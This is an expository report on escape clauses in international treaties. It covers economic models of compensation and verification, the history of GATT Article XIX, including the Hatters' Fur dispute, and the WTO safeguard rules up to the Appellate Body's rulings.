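# Compensation, Justification and Multilateral Review When States Invoke Escape Clauses

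## How an escape clause can separate real shocks from excuses

An escape clause is a treaty provision that lets a party temporarily suspend an obligation without breaching the treaty or leaving it. Trade agreements have contained such clauses since the 1940s. A government that has promised low tariffs may raise one when a surge of imports is ruining a domestic industry, but must lower it once the trouble passes. Several human rights treaties have a similar provision for wars and other emergencies, which lawyers call derogation. Drafters of rules for artificial intelligence must also decide whether to allow temporary escape and, if so, on what terms.

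The best-known trade escape clause comes from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty whose members promised one another maximum tariffs. Such market-opening promises are called concessions. The World Trade Organization (WTO) succeeded GATT in 1995, kept its rules and added a more court-like procedure for disputes. Under both, members may withdraw or modify concessions when unforeseen developments cause or threaten serious injury to domestic producers (Beshkar 2016). Trade lawyers call the resulting import restriction a safeguard. The European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty, protects civil liberties in the member states of the Council of Europe, and a court in Strasbourg hears complaints under it. Its escape clause lets a state declare that it is suspending some of those rights, though never the ban on torture, in war or another emergency that threatens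 the life of the nation.

A state that invokes an escape clause stays a party to the treaty and has to come back to the obligation. Withdrawal ends both its membership and its obligations. A withdrawing state usually has to give six or twelve months' notice, but under most treaties it doesn't have to give a reason, according to Helfer's survey of the legal and political research, *Flexibility in International Agreements*. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004 from a body of 5,416 multilateral treaties. A state that breaches a treaty remains a party but acts without relying on any permission, and its partners may treat it as a wrongdoer. Escape clauses also differ from permanent exceptions because they address shocks that the parties expect to pass, a distinction Pelc (2016) draws in *Making and Bending International Rules*. Under GATT, for example, a country could ban imports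 of toys with lead paint for as long as it wanted.

Under any escape clause, the state relying on it knows its own circumstances better than its partners do. A trade minister who says that the steel industry is near collapse knows how hard the steelmakers have lobbied, what the cabinet's private forecasts show and how many marginal seats contain a mill. Foreign governments see a petition and some press coverage. They can't easily tell a true invocation (reliance on the clause in a particular case) from an opportunistic one, in which the shock is absent, exaggerated or irrelevant.

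If an escape clause is too easy to use, as Helfer points out, self-serving claims multiply, and states that would have complied lose their reason to invest in complying. If it is too hard to use, some states never sign, and others sign and then break the treaty when compliance suddenly becomes much more burdensome.

### Making the state pay

One way to separate real shocks from excuses is to impose a penalty on any state that invokes the escape clause. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) shows when a penalty is enough, without anyone checking whether the shock is real.

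Rosendorff and Milner's model has two countries that trade with each other over many periods. In each period, a government cares about consumers, tariff revenue and the profits of its domestic firms, and the weight it puts on profits changes unpredictably. They deliberately leave the cause open; it might be a fall in world prices, a new technology or a change in campaign finance law. Each government knows the pressure it is under today, but not the pressure its partner is under or what either will face in future.

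Without an escape clause, a trade agreement is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each government does better by raising its tariff whatever the other does, but both are worse off when both do it. The usual way to sustain cooperation is to threaten to end it permanently after a single defection. This threat works as long as the greatest possible temptation to defect is smaller than the value of future cooperation. If a year can be bad enough for the temptation to exceed that value, such a year will eventually come and the agreement will end.

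The clause gives a government a third option, which is to raise its barrier for one period, accept a penalty that the treaty set in advance, and return to compliance in the next. Its partner doesn't retaliate, because it may want to use the clause itself one day.

Let B be the government's gain from raising the barrier in the current period, and let k be what it must pay to use the escape clause. The government complies when B is below k. When B is at least k, it uses the clause, pays k and then returns to compliance. This holds only if k is at or below a ceiling, K, above which the government would rather leave the agreement than pay.

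The ceiling follows from comparing the two ways of raising the barrier. Let d be the discount factor, the weight a government gives to the next period relative to this one. At d = 0.8 a benefit next year counts for 80 percent of the same benefit now. Let V be what the government gets per period while the treaty lives, and N what it gets per period once the treaty has broken down and both sides keep their barriers high. A benefit of 1 in every future period is worth d + d² + d³ and so on today, which adds up to d/(1−d). The two options are then worth:

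- escape, pay and return: B − k + [d/(1−d)]V
- defect for good: B + [d/(1−d)]N

The government is indifferent between them when k equals

K = [d/(1−d)](V − N).

The size of the shock determines whether a government wants relief, but not whether it then pays compensation or leaves the agreement. That choice depends only on how the compensation compares with the future benefits the government would lose by leaving.

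If V − N is 3 and d is 0.8, then d/(1−d) is 4 and K is 12. In this example, each period brings either a common shock, in which raising the barrier is worth 2 to the government, or a rare one, in which it is worth 14. The table shows the government's best move at three prices and its gain relative to complying.

| Price k | Common shock (B = 2) | Rare shock (B = 14) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Escapes, gains 1 | Escapes, gains 13 |
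| 5 | Complies; escape would lose 3 | Escapes, gains 9 |
| 13 | Complies; escape would lose 11 | Leaves for good, gains 2; escape would gain only 1 |

If the price of using the escape clause is 1, the state uses it in every period, so its promise doesn't constrain it. At a price of 13, the state complies in ordinary times but leaves the agreement in the first real shock, because it would lose 12 in cooperation by leaving and 13 by staying. At a price of 5, it uses the clause only in the rare shock and then returns to compliance. Any price above 2 and up to 12 has the same effect.

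That range shrinks as governments become more short-sighted. At d = 0.5 the ceiling falls to 3, leaving workable prices between 2 and 3. At d = 0.4 the ceiling is 2 and no price separates the two shocks. Rosendorff and Milner stress that their treaty can survive at any discount factor if the price is low enough. That is true under their definition, which counts a paid escape as cooperation, but at d = 0.4 the treaty in this example survives only with the state escaping in every period.

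Holding V fixed simplifies Rosendorff and Milner's model, but it makes an escape clause with a low price look better than it is. V depends on how often the parties escape, and therefore on k, the price of escaping. In the model, two states that escape in the same period each receive what they would have received had the treaty broken down, minus k. If k is 1 and both escape every time, the treaty, though still in force, is worth N − 1 per period. That is worse than having no treaty, so the states have no reason to keep paying. The full model therefore lets V vary with k and sets the ceiling on k where the price of escaping equals the future benefits a state would lose by not paying. It also has the two countries bargain over k beforehand. Identical countries choose the price that makes the treaty most valuable to both. Unequal countries would disagree, because a government that lobbies capture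 easily wants a low price and one that can withstand shocks wants a high one.

The scheme is appealing because the international institution only has to confirm that the state has paid and tell the other states. No official has to decide whether an industry was really failing. But because no one examines the state's reasons, the payment shows only how badly a government wants relief, not why. A cabinet beholden to one manufacturer may have a B of 14, and the model still counts its shock as real. Treaty texts are stricter, requiring serious injury or a threat to the life of the nation, and a state can badly want relief without having faced either.

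It is also unclear whether governments provide compensation in practice. Helfer reports research by Pelc showing that compensation under the GATT escape clause shrank to a trivial role while governments kept using the clause. That is hard to reconcile with a theory in which the system depends on compensation.

Rosendorff and Milner also use the model to explain which agreements have escape clauses. Leaders want these clauses where they fear sudden domestic pressure, and including them makes an agreement easier to conclude because nobody is locked permanently into the original terms. Trade and exchange-rate agreements fit this pattern. Arms control agreements mostly lack such clauses. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, most of the agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks and the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces had no provision for temporary suspension, though some let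 a party withdraw after notice. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that voters and lobbies take less interest in missiles than in tariffs, and that the military, the constituency that matters most, often has a seat at the negotiation. They did not test this explanation. Another that fits the same facts is that a tariff can be removed after a year with modest harm, while suspending a limit on missiles for a year may permanently change the balance of forces.

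### Why a free escape clause adds nothing

An escape clause could simply let a state exceed its normal limit in exceptional times, without requiring anything in return. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, proved that such a clause is worthless if partners cannot verify how much political pressure a government is under and if tariff promises are ceilings. The second condition holds in GATT and the WTO, where a member promises not to exceed a stated tariff but may charge less. On the first condition, Bagwell and Staiger accept that partners can see that some pressure exists, and their argument requires only that partners cannot verify its extent.

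In the model, a government gives its import-competing producers a weight between 1 (no favour) and 1.75. At a weight of 1, the best tariff for the two countries together is zero, but a government acting alone would set 0.05. At 1.5, the jointly best tariff is about 0.105, and a government acting alone would set 0.125. A well-made treaty would therefore allow higher tariffs when political pressure is high, because they serve the two governments together, judged by the governments' own objectives. But at every weight, a government acting alone would set a tariff above the jointly best one, so every government has a reason to overstate the pressure it faces.

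Suppose a treaty sets an ordinary ceiling of 10 percent and an escape ceiling of 20 percent. A government that wants to charge 8 percent can do so without the escape clause. Governments that want to charge 12 or 18 percent declare exceptional circumstances and do so under the higher ceiling. The lower ceiling therefore constrains no one, and the treaty works as if it had a single ceiling of 20 percent. The parties could have written that ceiling directly or chosen a better single one. Bagwell and Staiger examine every way of arranging two ceilings and find none that beats the best single ceiling.

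An escape clause needs to place a heavier burden on a government making an excuse than on one facing a real crisis. This report examines compensation, justification and multilateral review as three ways to do so.

The treaty can require a state that invokes the clause to charge a tariff of exactly 20 percent. In the model, a government's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred tariff, so it chooses whichever permitted tariff is nearer. The government that wanted 12 percent now stays at 10, while the one that wanted 18 invokes the clause and has to charge 20. This separates the two governments, but some tariffs end up higher than even the escaping government wanted, which hurts both it and its partner. GATT and the WTO have never used this form.

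A side payment to the partner avoids that waste. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, the penalty for using the escape clause benefits nobody, whereas Bagwell and Staiger's payment goes from one government to the other, so the two countries together lose nothing. To keep governments honest, the payment must rise with the tariff by exactly as much as each increase is worth to the government imposing it. At the jointly best tariff, that amount equals the extra harm to the partner. The honest schedule therefore fully compensates the partner for harm beyond that of the lowest tariff the schedule allows, and a state that must compensate for all of this harm will impose it only when its own gain is larger. If governments are patient enough, this produces the best tariff for every level of pressure, which the other two remedies do not guarantee. Patience matters because a government can always raise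 the tariff and then refuse to pay. GATT never required cash, but its compensation rules, under which the escaping state offers new concessions to those it harms, seem to be a rough version of this scheme. Bagwell and Staiger were uneasy that the WTO had suspended the right to compensation for the first three years of many safeguards.

The remaining option is a waiting period, which requires no payment. A state that has used the clause may not use it again for a while, so a government with a moderate grievance may prefer to save it for later. WTO law contains such a rule. The first paper to make a formal argument for it proves that the rule beats the best single ceiling for patient governments when every level of pressure is equally likely, or nearly so, and the escape ceiling is only slightly above the ordinary one.

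How well it deters depends on how often real shocks come. Return to the two shocks worth 2 and 14, keep d at 0.8, and let escape be free except that the state must sit out the next period. Write q for the chance of the rare shock and v for the value of holding an unused right to escape. A state that saves the right for rare shocks has

v = q(14 + 0.64v) + (1 − q)(0.8v),

because it either collects 14 and regains the right two periods later, or carries the right into the next period. Spending the right on a common shock costs it 0.8v − 0.64v, or 0.16v. If the rare shock comes one period in four, that cost is about 2.3, more than the 2 to be gained, and the state waits. If it comes one period in ten, the cost is about 1.0 and the state spends the right on a trifle. A wait of three periods would restore the deterrent. It would also leave the state without lawful relief for three periods, and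 a second shock of 14 in that time, set against a ceiling of 12, would drive it out of the treaty altogether. The rarer the true emergency, the longer the wait has to be, and the greater the damage if two emergencies fall close together.

The argument so far assumes that the pressure in each period is unrelated to the pressure in the last. *Self-Enforcing Trade Agreements and Private Information* (Bagwell, 2009) assumes instead that pressure persists. A government that sets a low tariff then reveals that it is "weak", meaning unlikely to retaliate effectively in future if others cheat. To hide this, it may set a higher tariff than it otherwise would. A tariff can therefore be higher than circumstances warrant because the government fears looking weak, even if no lobby is pushing for it.

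### Checking the claim

The remaining approach is to find out whether the shock is real. In *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, Beshkar and Bond (2017) assume that a government can prove its circumstances to its partners, but only through a procedure that takes money and time. Economists call this costly verification. In trade, the procedure is a domestic investigation into whether imports have injured an industry, which may lead to a dispute.

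The best agreement in this model has two zones. Up to a cap, the government can set any tariff without justifying it. To exceed the cap, it must pay for verification, and it is then allowed the tariff that is best for the two countries jointly, given the facts it has proved. The government gains nothing by lying, because it doesn't have to give reasons below the cap and verification reveals the truth above it.

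The agreement allows escape once pressure is high enough that the joint benefit of a higher tariff covers the cost of the procedure. An importing government would prefer a lower threshold because it ignores the harm to foreign exporters, so the agreement has to reject some claims that are true but small. Beshkar and Bond compare this with the requirement in WTO law that injury be "serious". When verification costs less, the best tariff cap falls or stays the same, because governments need less slack below the cap if they can count on being able to exceed it. Beshkar and Bond cite earlier work by Kucik and Reinhardt, who found that countries with antidumping laws, and so with investigative machinery already in place, promised lower maximum tariffs.

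Governments seldom use the procedure. Across 106 WTO members and some 416,000 combinations of country and product, Beshkar and Bond found that governments opened safeguard cases on 0.39 percent between 1995 and 2010, and adopted safeguards on 0.16 percent. On 54 percent, the country's actual tariff in 2007 was below its ceiling, so it could have raised the tariff without invoking an escape clause. They call adoption "a rare event" even where it is most likely. Their model predicts more escapes where a country buys enough of a product to move the world price, because other countries will have insisted on a tight ceiling there. They estimate that the likelihood of a safeguard rises from 0.05 percent near the bottom of the range of such market power to 1 percent near the top by one measure, and from 0.2 to 0.7 percent by another.

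Rare use of the clause is weak evidence that its procedure screens out excuses. Governments with room under their tariff caps did not need the clause, and others could use antidumping duties, which require a charge of unfair pricing but no compensation. The rate of use also varies. *A Sudden Surge of Safeguard Investigations* (2026), a post on a trade law blog, counts 4 safeguard investigations opened by WTO members in 2022, 12 in 2023, 16 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 21 in roughly the first half of 2026. The record for a full year is 34, in 2002. In October 2026 the WTO's safeguards committee reviewed actions on 39 products, and the WTO (2026) reported that members had noted the increasing use of such actions.

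The model's strongest assumption is that verification reveals the exact truth to everyone. In practice, the investigators may be officials of the government invoking the clause, and injury to an industry usually has several causes at once. Beshkar and Bond also leave out payments, so their model cannot compare a good investigation with well-designed compensation. Bagwell and Staiger had raised that question at the end of their article without answering it. They asked whether the WTO, with a stronger legal system than GATT's, was trying to force disclosure of the facts where GATT had relied on compensation, and whether this was practical.

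### Price, time limit, public reasons, outside review

Treaties in force mix four checks, in very different proportions.

Requiring compensation suits obligations between states that can trade one benefit for another. In trade, the state invoking the escape clause offers compensation, and if the harmed states find it too small, they may rebalance by withdrawing concessions of equal value. Compensation is much harder to apply to human rights. When a government detains people without trial, it mostly harms its own residents, so there is no foreign state to compensate.

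A time limit reduces what a government can gain by invoking the clause on a false pretext. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, every escape lasts one period by assumption, but a real government that has protected an industry for a year will face pressure from that industry to continue. An expiry date requires the government to lower the barrier or justify it again with newer facts. A waiting period then prevents it from letting the measure lapse and immediately starting another.

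Public reasons are easy to write, so they deter false claims only if someone can contradict them, such as a domestic court, an opposition party, a rival industry, or another government with its own data. Some arms control treaties require a withdrawing state to explain itself but, Helfer notes, generally let that state decide whether the condition for withdrawal has been met. Lawyers call an exception self-judging when the invoking state claims final authority to decide whether its conditions are met.

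Under outside review, the government invoking the clause no longer has the final say on whether its claim is valid. Much depends on when the review happens. Requiring prior approval can stop a false claim before it does any harm, but it makes a country in a real emergency wait for an answer. Review afterwards lets the government act immediately, but it also leaves a false claim in effect until the ruling.

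## Paying for escape under GATT Article XIX, 1947 to 1994

Governments did not need anyone's approval to use Article XIX, GATT's escape clause. A government could raise its tariff and argue with its trading partners afterwards. The partners' main protection was their right to withdraw equivalent trade concessions if the government did not compensate them.

Article XIX closely follows the first detailed escape clause, which appeared in a 1942 trade agreement between the United States and Mexico, according to *Article XIX Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products*, a chapter of the WTO's guide to how members applied GATT. The United States put similar clauses into other bilateral agreements and then proposed one for the multilateral treaty. At the Havana trade conference of 1947-48, a delegate explained that the clause was meant to give governments time to correct miscalculations in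 their tariff promises.

### The conditions and the price

A government invoking Article XIX had to show that imports of a product had increased, and that the increase resulted from both "unforeseen developments" and the government's obligations under the treaty, such as a tariff cut. An increase relative to domestic production was enough, so an industry could qualify if its output fell while imports did not grow. The imports also had to cause or threaten serious injury to domestic producers of the same or a directly competing product. Relief could be only as extensive and last only as long as the injury required, but the article set no maximum number of years.

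A government invoking Article XIX had to notify the other members in writing, as far ahead as practicable, and consult those with a substantial export interest. In critical circumstances it could act first and consult immediately afterwards, and governments did so in many cases.

If the consultations failed, the government could go ahead anyway. The exporting states then had ninety days to suspend "substantially equivalent" concessions, on thirty days' notice, unless the members jointly disapproved, which they never did. The word "compensation" does not appear in the article, but the practice arose from bargaining because a state that offered enough could avoid retaliation.

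Schwartz and Sykes (2002), in *The Economic Structure of Renegotiation and Dispute Resolution in the WTO/GATT System*, compare this arrangement to damages in contract law. A company can often break a contract without the other side's consent, but it has to pay for the other side's loss, much as in Bagwell and Staiger's payment scheme. If consent were required, a court wouldn't have to measure the loss, but the other side could hold out for more. The weakness of damages is that someone has to calculate the amount correctly.

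GATT had no arbitrator to settle disagreements over the amount of damage. In 1982 the European Economic Community (EEC) proposed to retaliate against Australian restrictions on cars and footwear, and it sought redress for seven years of injury to its carmakers. Australia replied that the EEC had measured its car losses from a single unusual year, 1974, and that imports of EEC cars had risen when measured against the usual three-year average. It also rejected any claim for past years. In 1985 the EEC put the damage from Canadian footwear quotas at 58 million Canadian dollars, and Canada did not accept the calculation.

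### Hatters' Fur

The first dispute under Article XIX concerned women's hats. Lawyers often call it *Hatters' Fur*, although the United States restricted imports of the fur itself in a separate action. In 1947 the United States had lowered its tariff on women's fur felt hats and on hat bodies, the felt shapes used to make them. Three years later the Tariff Commission, a federal agency, unanimously recommended withdrawing the concession on hats and bodies worth between $9 and $24 a dozen, according to *The Assistant to the President (Steelman) to the Secretary of State* (Steelman, 1950). The president proposed to withdraw it from 1 December 1950. Hansard (1950) shows that the British trade minister had told Parliament the date and price range by 26 October, so exporters had at least five weeks' notice.

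Czechoslovakia, one of the exporters, complained in GATT's *Assured Life of Tariff Concessions with Regard to Article XIX* that an emergency must be "fully proved", not just announced. The United States had shown that hat imports were rising, but the Czechoslovak delegation argued that nobody could call an increase unforeseen when GATT existed to increase trade. Even after the 1947 cut, the American tariff was roughly 47 to 55 percent, against 25 percent in Britain and 15 percent in Sweden. The delegation concluded that an industry struggling behind such a tariff was inefficient, and that the tariff cut had not caused its troubles.

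GATT's members referred the complaint to a working party of eight states under a Belgian chairman. Both sides of the dispute sat on it, according to the WTO's *Assured Life of Tariff Concessions with regard to Article XIX*. The working party also included France and Italy, which exported hats too but settled with the United States in return for benefits elsewhere.

The sharpest disagreement was over the word "unforeseen". American delegates said it was enough that their negotiators had not in fact foreseen the surge. The State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation to the Sixth Session* conceded that this meant accepting the American claim as sufficient. The delegates' fallback argument was that any serious injury must be unforeseen, because no government would have granted the concession if it had expected the injury, but on that reading the condition would exclude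 nothing. All the other members preferred an objective test of what a negotiator could reasonably have foreseen in 1947. They agreed that a new fashion did not qualify, because hat styles always change. But most of them accepted that nobody could have predicted how far this one would affect competition, though the Czechoslovak delegate said he could not follow the logic.

To assess injury, the working party looked at production, prices and jobs. American output was lower in 1949 and the first half of 1950 than in 1948, and employment was down. Corse (1951), in the telegram *The Acting Chairman of the United States Delegation to the Torquay Conference*, reported that felt hat workers were especially vulnerable because of their age, their specialised skills and their concentration in a few towns. Czechoslovakia countered that output had never dropped below its 1947 level and that American production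 of velour hats, the new fashion, was growing quickly.

The working party found the data inconclusive on whether the injury was serious. It could not question witnesses from the hat-making towns as the Tariff Commission had done, and it thought governments would inevitably take their own producers' fears more seriously than an international body would. It therefore gave the United States "the benefit of any reasonable doubt" and held that Czechoslovakia had failed to prove the absence of serious injury. Czechoslovakia had proposed that the United States bear the burden of proof. Under the working party's standard, a government with some evidence of harm would probably win.

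The working party rejected the idea that only the invoking state could judge its own claim. Its chairman told the members so when they debated the report in October 1951, according to GATT's *Summary Record of the Nineteenth Meeting* (1951). The American delegate accepted the review but maintained that compliance was for the invoking state to decide. The Dutch delegate worried that governments would cite the case in the next recession, since falling employment was the main reason for the American action. Denmark objected to passages that seemed to let countries protect uneconomic industries. The members adopted the report over Czechoslovakia's opposition.

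It is hard to know how far the Cold War affected this leniency. The United States was seeking release from all its GATT obligations to Czechoslovakia, and the State Department advised its delegates to try to obtain it before the debate on hats. The department also found the report much less critical than it had expected. American screening of requests for relief may have been stricter than the screening in Geneva. The Danish delegate recalled the Americans saying that the Tariff Commission had received numerous requests to invoke the clause and had granted only this one.

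The working party told the United States to keep the hat trade under review and restore the concession when it could. Compensation made restoration harder. France had agreed to the American action in exchange for permission to renegotiate some of its own tariffs, and Italy had received new concessions. As Corse pointed out in another telegram, restoring the hat concession would mean undoing those deals. The United States never restored it. In 1956 it replaced the concession through GATT's separate procedure for permanent changes, and the settlement took account of what France and Italy had already received.

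### How often governments paid

A 1987 study by GATT's secretariat found 20 cases in which governments had agreed or offered compensation. The WTO reproduces the study's figures along with a list of all 150 actions that governments notified under Article XIX. Sorted by starting date, the list shows no compensation after 1987.

| Action began | Actions | Compensation agreed or offered | Retaliation carried out |
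|---|---|---|---|
| 1950-59 | 19 | 10 | 2 |
| 1960-69 | 35 | 8 | 2 |
| 1970-79 | 47 | 1 | 1 |
| 1980-89 | 37 | 1 | 1 |
| 1990-94 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Some actions led to both compensation and retaliation. In 127 of the 150, the list records neither.

The compensation also became less generous. When Britain restricted imports of synthetic yarn in 1980, the EEC compensated the United States by making tariff cuts in September that it had already promised for the following January. Canada had done something similar in 1968, when it restricted potato imports and brought forward a planned cut in its duty on cranberries.

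Retaliation was rare throughout. The Benelux countries retaliated over hatters' fur in 1952, and Turkey soon did so over dried figs. The EEC retaliated in 1962 against American duties on carpets and sheet glass, the United States in 1974 against Canadian beef quotas, and Canada and the EEC in the 1980s against American restrictions on specialty steel. The EEC also proposed retaliation against six Australian and Canadian measures that began between 1974 and 1985, but the list shows all six only as proposals. In 1984 the chairman of GATT's council reported general agreement that some members could use the right to retaliate more effectively than others. A government whose tariff hurt only small exporters could expect to face no retaliation.

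Article XIX set no fixed time limit, so some escapes lasted for decades. Australia restricted imports of used four-wheel-drive vehicles in 1967 and lifted the restriction in 1989.

Even in the 1950s, compensation rarely accompanied what the pricing theory describes, a short escape followed by a return to the original promise. Eight of the ten actions with compensation ended in a permanent renegotiation of the tariff, as the hats case did, while none of the nine without compensation did. The numbers are small, but they suggest that governments compensated mainly when they did not expect to return to the original promise.

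### Cheaper ways out

From the late 1950s, governments increasingly dealt with import surges outside Article XIX. The best-known device was the voluntary export restraint, in which the exporting country agreed to limit its sales. In teaching materials on trade law, the Jean Monnet Program (2006) describes many of these agreements as voluntary only in form, because the exporter expected something worse if it refused.

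Most members understood Article XIX to require equal treatment of all suppliers. A government that wanted to limit shirt imports from one country therefore had to restrict shirts from every country, and each supplier it hurt could then ask for compensation. Export restraints were attractive because they affected only the country whose exports were causing the trouble.

The EEC tried to get the same result under Article XIX in 1977 by limiting Britain's imports of television sets from Korea alone. Many governments objected in GATT's council that the clause did not allow discrimination. The EEC withdrew the quota in 1979, once Korea had agreed to restrain its exports. Spain replaced its Article XIX restrictions on cheese with export restraints in 1980, and the EEC did the same with Korean stoneware in 1983, less than four months after imposing a quota.

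Export restraints also paid the exporters, although governments did not call this compensation. Suppose foreign firms make shoes for $9 a pair and sell 1.5 million pairs at $10, for a profit of $1.5 million. The importing country wants to cut sales to 1 million pairs, which will raise the shop price to $12. If it uses a $2 tariff, its treasury collects $2 million and the foreign firms, still receiving $10 a pair, earn $1 million. If the exporting country limits shipments instead, its firms can charge $12 and earn $3 million, more than under free trade. An exporting government therefore had good reason to agree to a restraint if the alternative was a tariff.

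This payment was a weak check on excuses because the government seeking relief bore little of it. Consumers in the importing country paid most of it through higher prices, and their government lost only tariff revenue that it might never have collected. Other exporters received nothing and could end up worse off. After Japan agreed in December 1958 to limit its sales of casual footwear to Australia, importers turned to Hong Kong and elsewhere, and within months Australia restricted footwear from every source. The EEC reached restraint agreements with four apple-growing countries in the southern hemisphere and then suspended apple imports from Chile. A GATT panel found in 1980 that the suspension broke the rules against discrimination.

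Export restraints were probably illegal as well. GATT generally prohibited export restrictions, and its director-general noted in 1984 that these agreements were outside the rules only in the sense that governments had not formally brought them to GATT. The importing and exporting governments had both agreed to the restraints, so neither was likely to complain. When a panel examined Japan's controls on semiconductor exports in 1988, Japan argued that they were not legally binding. The panel ruled that the prohibition covered any government measure restricting exports, whatever its legal form.

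Governments could also restrict imports through antidumping duties. Rosendorff and Milner cite economists who called antidumping laws "a poor man's" escape clause. An industry hurt by imports could often choose whether to request escape clause relief or allege dumping. If it alleged dumping, it still had to pay to produce evidence of injury, but its government owed no compensation because the foreign firm was supposedly at fault.

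### Did the price fail?

Krzysztof Pelc, a political scientist who studied GATT's archives, argues in a 2009 article and in *Making and Bending International Rules* that compensation was common only in the 1950s. After that, he says, governments justified escape by appealing to exceptional circumstances, and their partners judged the appeal by how severe the shock was and whether it came from outside the country. Such a test can work without compensation because it is much harder for a government to fake a world recession, which its partners can see in their own trade figures, than to exaggerate the complaints of a domestic lobby.

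The decline from ten cases in 19 to one in 47 strongly supports the first part of this argument. One alternative explanation is that governments changed the kind of barrier they used. Compensation usually accompanied tariff increases, and the share of actions using quotas and other non-tariff measures rose from about 20 percent in the 1950s to 70 percent in the 1970s. But the share using tariffs recovered to about half in 1980-87, and compensation did not recover.

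There is less evidence that partners screened claims by their severity and origin. The working party on hats applied roughly those tests, but leniently. The WTO lists only one other formal complaint about an Article XIX action, which Hong Kong brought against Norwegian textile quotas. The panel ruled on discrimination and did not reject Norway's claim of injury. Any serious screening must have happened in private consultations or in domestic agencies, which could be slow. American fur cutters applied for protection in June 1950, according to an American note to GATT, and the higher duty took effect in February 1952.

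The pricing theory predicts that governments will constantly use an escape clause that requires no compensation. They did invoke Article XIX more often as compensation disappeared, but 47 times in a decade is not constant use, particularly as GATT had many more members by the 1970s. Pelc's account can explain this restraint, since governments still had to present a plausible emergency. The easier substitutes for Article XIX can also explain it, if governments with weak claims used those instead.

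Substitutes for Article XIX, such as negotiated export restraints, also make the compensation figures hard to interpret. Governments avoided the article partly because it still exposed them to compensation claims from every supplier and to retaliation from the strongest. They probably invoked it when they did not expect to owe compensation, and otherwise negotiated an export restraint. The number of compensated actions would then fall even if the prospect of owing compensation still influenced their choices.

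The theory therefore holds only for a treaty that closes off easier ways to escape. Article XIX left them open, and it relied on injured states to obtain compensation, which weak states could not do. The GATT record cannot show how much of the decline came from governments substituting export restraints and how much from Pelc's appeals to exception, because governments seldom brought their export restraints to GATT. The WTO agreement of 1994 banned those restraints.

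## The WTO safeguard rules and the American steel tariffs of 2002

The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards*, which took effect in January 1995, bans export restraints. Neither exporting nor importing members may seek, take or maintain them, or encourage companies to arrange them privately. Members had four years to phase out existing restraints, but each importing member could keep one until the end of 1999. The annex lists only one such exception, for Japanese cars and light trucks sold in Europe.

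Some economists criticized the ban. Bagwell and Staiger see some merit in export restraints, which compensate the exporting country much as their model recommends. Sykes (2004), in *The Persistent Puzzles of Safeguards*, doubts that the WTO can enforce the ban when neither side has a reason to complain. He also says that the negotiators wanted governments to return to temporary, disciplined safeguards. They therefore had to make safeguards attractive again without opening them to any government with a struggling industry. They reduced the trade concessions that a government had to offer in return for using safeguards, and added procedural requirements and time limits.

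### More procedure, fixed time limits

A government can impose a safeguard only after its own authorities have investigated under procedures it published beforehand. Importers, exporters and other interested parties must have a chance to present evidence and answer one another, including on whether the safeguard would serve the public interest. The authorities must then publish their findings and reasons on all important issues of fact and law.

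The agreement defines serious injury as "a significant overall impairment in the position of a domestic industry". Investigators must examine the growth of imports and their market share, and the industry's sales, output, productivity, use of capacity, profits and employment. If they find only a threat of injury, the injury must be clearly imminent. When delay would cause lasting damage, a government can act on a preliminary finding for up to 200 days. It should use tariffs and refund them if the full investigation finds no injury.

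The investigators still work for the government that wants relief, but their published report at least lets exporters and other governments check the reasoning.

A safeguard can initially last up to four years. The government can extend it to a total of eight if a new investigation shows that the industry still needs protection and is adjusting to competition. Developing countries can extend theirs to a total of ten. If a safeguard is expected to last more than a year, the government must loosen it at regular intervals, and if it lasts more than three years, the government must review it by its midpoint.

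After a safeguard ends, the government generally cannot impose another on the same product for as long as the first one lasted or for two years, whichever is longer. A government that protected shoes for six years must therefore wait six years before imposing another safeguard on shoes. The waiting period is a weaker deterrent because it covers only the product concerned, so a government that protects shoes this year can still protect glass next year. Governments can repeat safeguards of 180 days or less sooner.

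Governments must notify the WTO's Committee on Safeguards, which is open to all members, when they begin an investigation, find injury, or decide to impose or extend a safeguard. If an affected member asks, the committee can determine whether the government followed the required procedure, but it cannot approve or veto the safeguard. A member that disputes the substance of a claim must bring a case under the WTO's general dispute procedure, usually while the safeguard is already in force.

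### Three years without retaliation

The agreement keeps Article XIX's right to rebalance, with the same 90-day limit and 30 days' notice. Exporting states can use it if consultations do not settle compensation within 30 days.

Article 8.3 removes this right for the first three years of a safeguard if the measure responds to an absolute increase in imports and conforms to the agreement.

If a country's steel imports rise from 100,000 to 120,000 tonnes, the increase is absolute. If imports stay at 100,000 tonnes while domestic output falls from 400,000 to 300,000, imports have risen only relative to output, from 25 to 33 percent of it. In that case the government can still impose a safeguard, but exporting countries can retaliate without waiting three years.

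The conformity condition is harder to apply because the article does not name anyone to decide whether a safeguard conforms. An exporting state that believes a safeguard does not conform can retaliate at once and risk losing a case over its retaliation, or wait for a ruling.

Schwartz and Sykes attribute the bargain to the WTO's stronger courts. Under the GATT, a state that lost a case could block any sanction against it, but the WTO removed that power. They argue that members could therefore rely on litigation instead of compensation to check abuse. Importing countries could ordinarily restrict imports for three years without compensating exporters, but they gave up export restraints and open-ended safeguards. In return, exporting countries gained expiry dates and a court that could rule against false claims. The bargain depended largely on whether that court could tell false claims from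 true ones.

### What the Appellate Body required

The Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals tribunal, set three demanding tests for safeguards. One concerned the "unforeseen developments" that Article XIX of the 1947 GATT requires. Governments had long ignored the phrase, which appears in neither the American safeguards law of 1974 nor the 1994 Agreement on Safeguards. In a 1999 dispute over Korean limits on dairy imports, a panel held that the phrase no longer imposed a separate condition. The Appellate Body reversed that finding because an interpreter may not disregard a whole clause of a treaty. It endorsed the test from the hats case, which asks what the negotiators could reasonably have foreseen.

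In 2001, in a case about American restrictions on lamb, the Appellate Body ruled that a government has to demonstrate unforeseen developments before it imposes a safeguard. American investigators had not considered the matter because their statute did not require it. The Appellate Body called that "not surprising" but did not accept it as a defence. Grossman and Sykes object in *United States – Definitive Safeguard Measures on Imports of Certain Steel Products* that the Appellate Body never explained how the test works in a treaty that lasts for decades. If a country has cut its tariff on a product in several rounds of talks, it is unclear which negotiators' expectations count.

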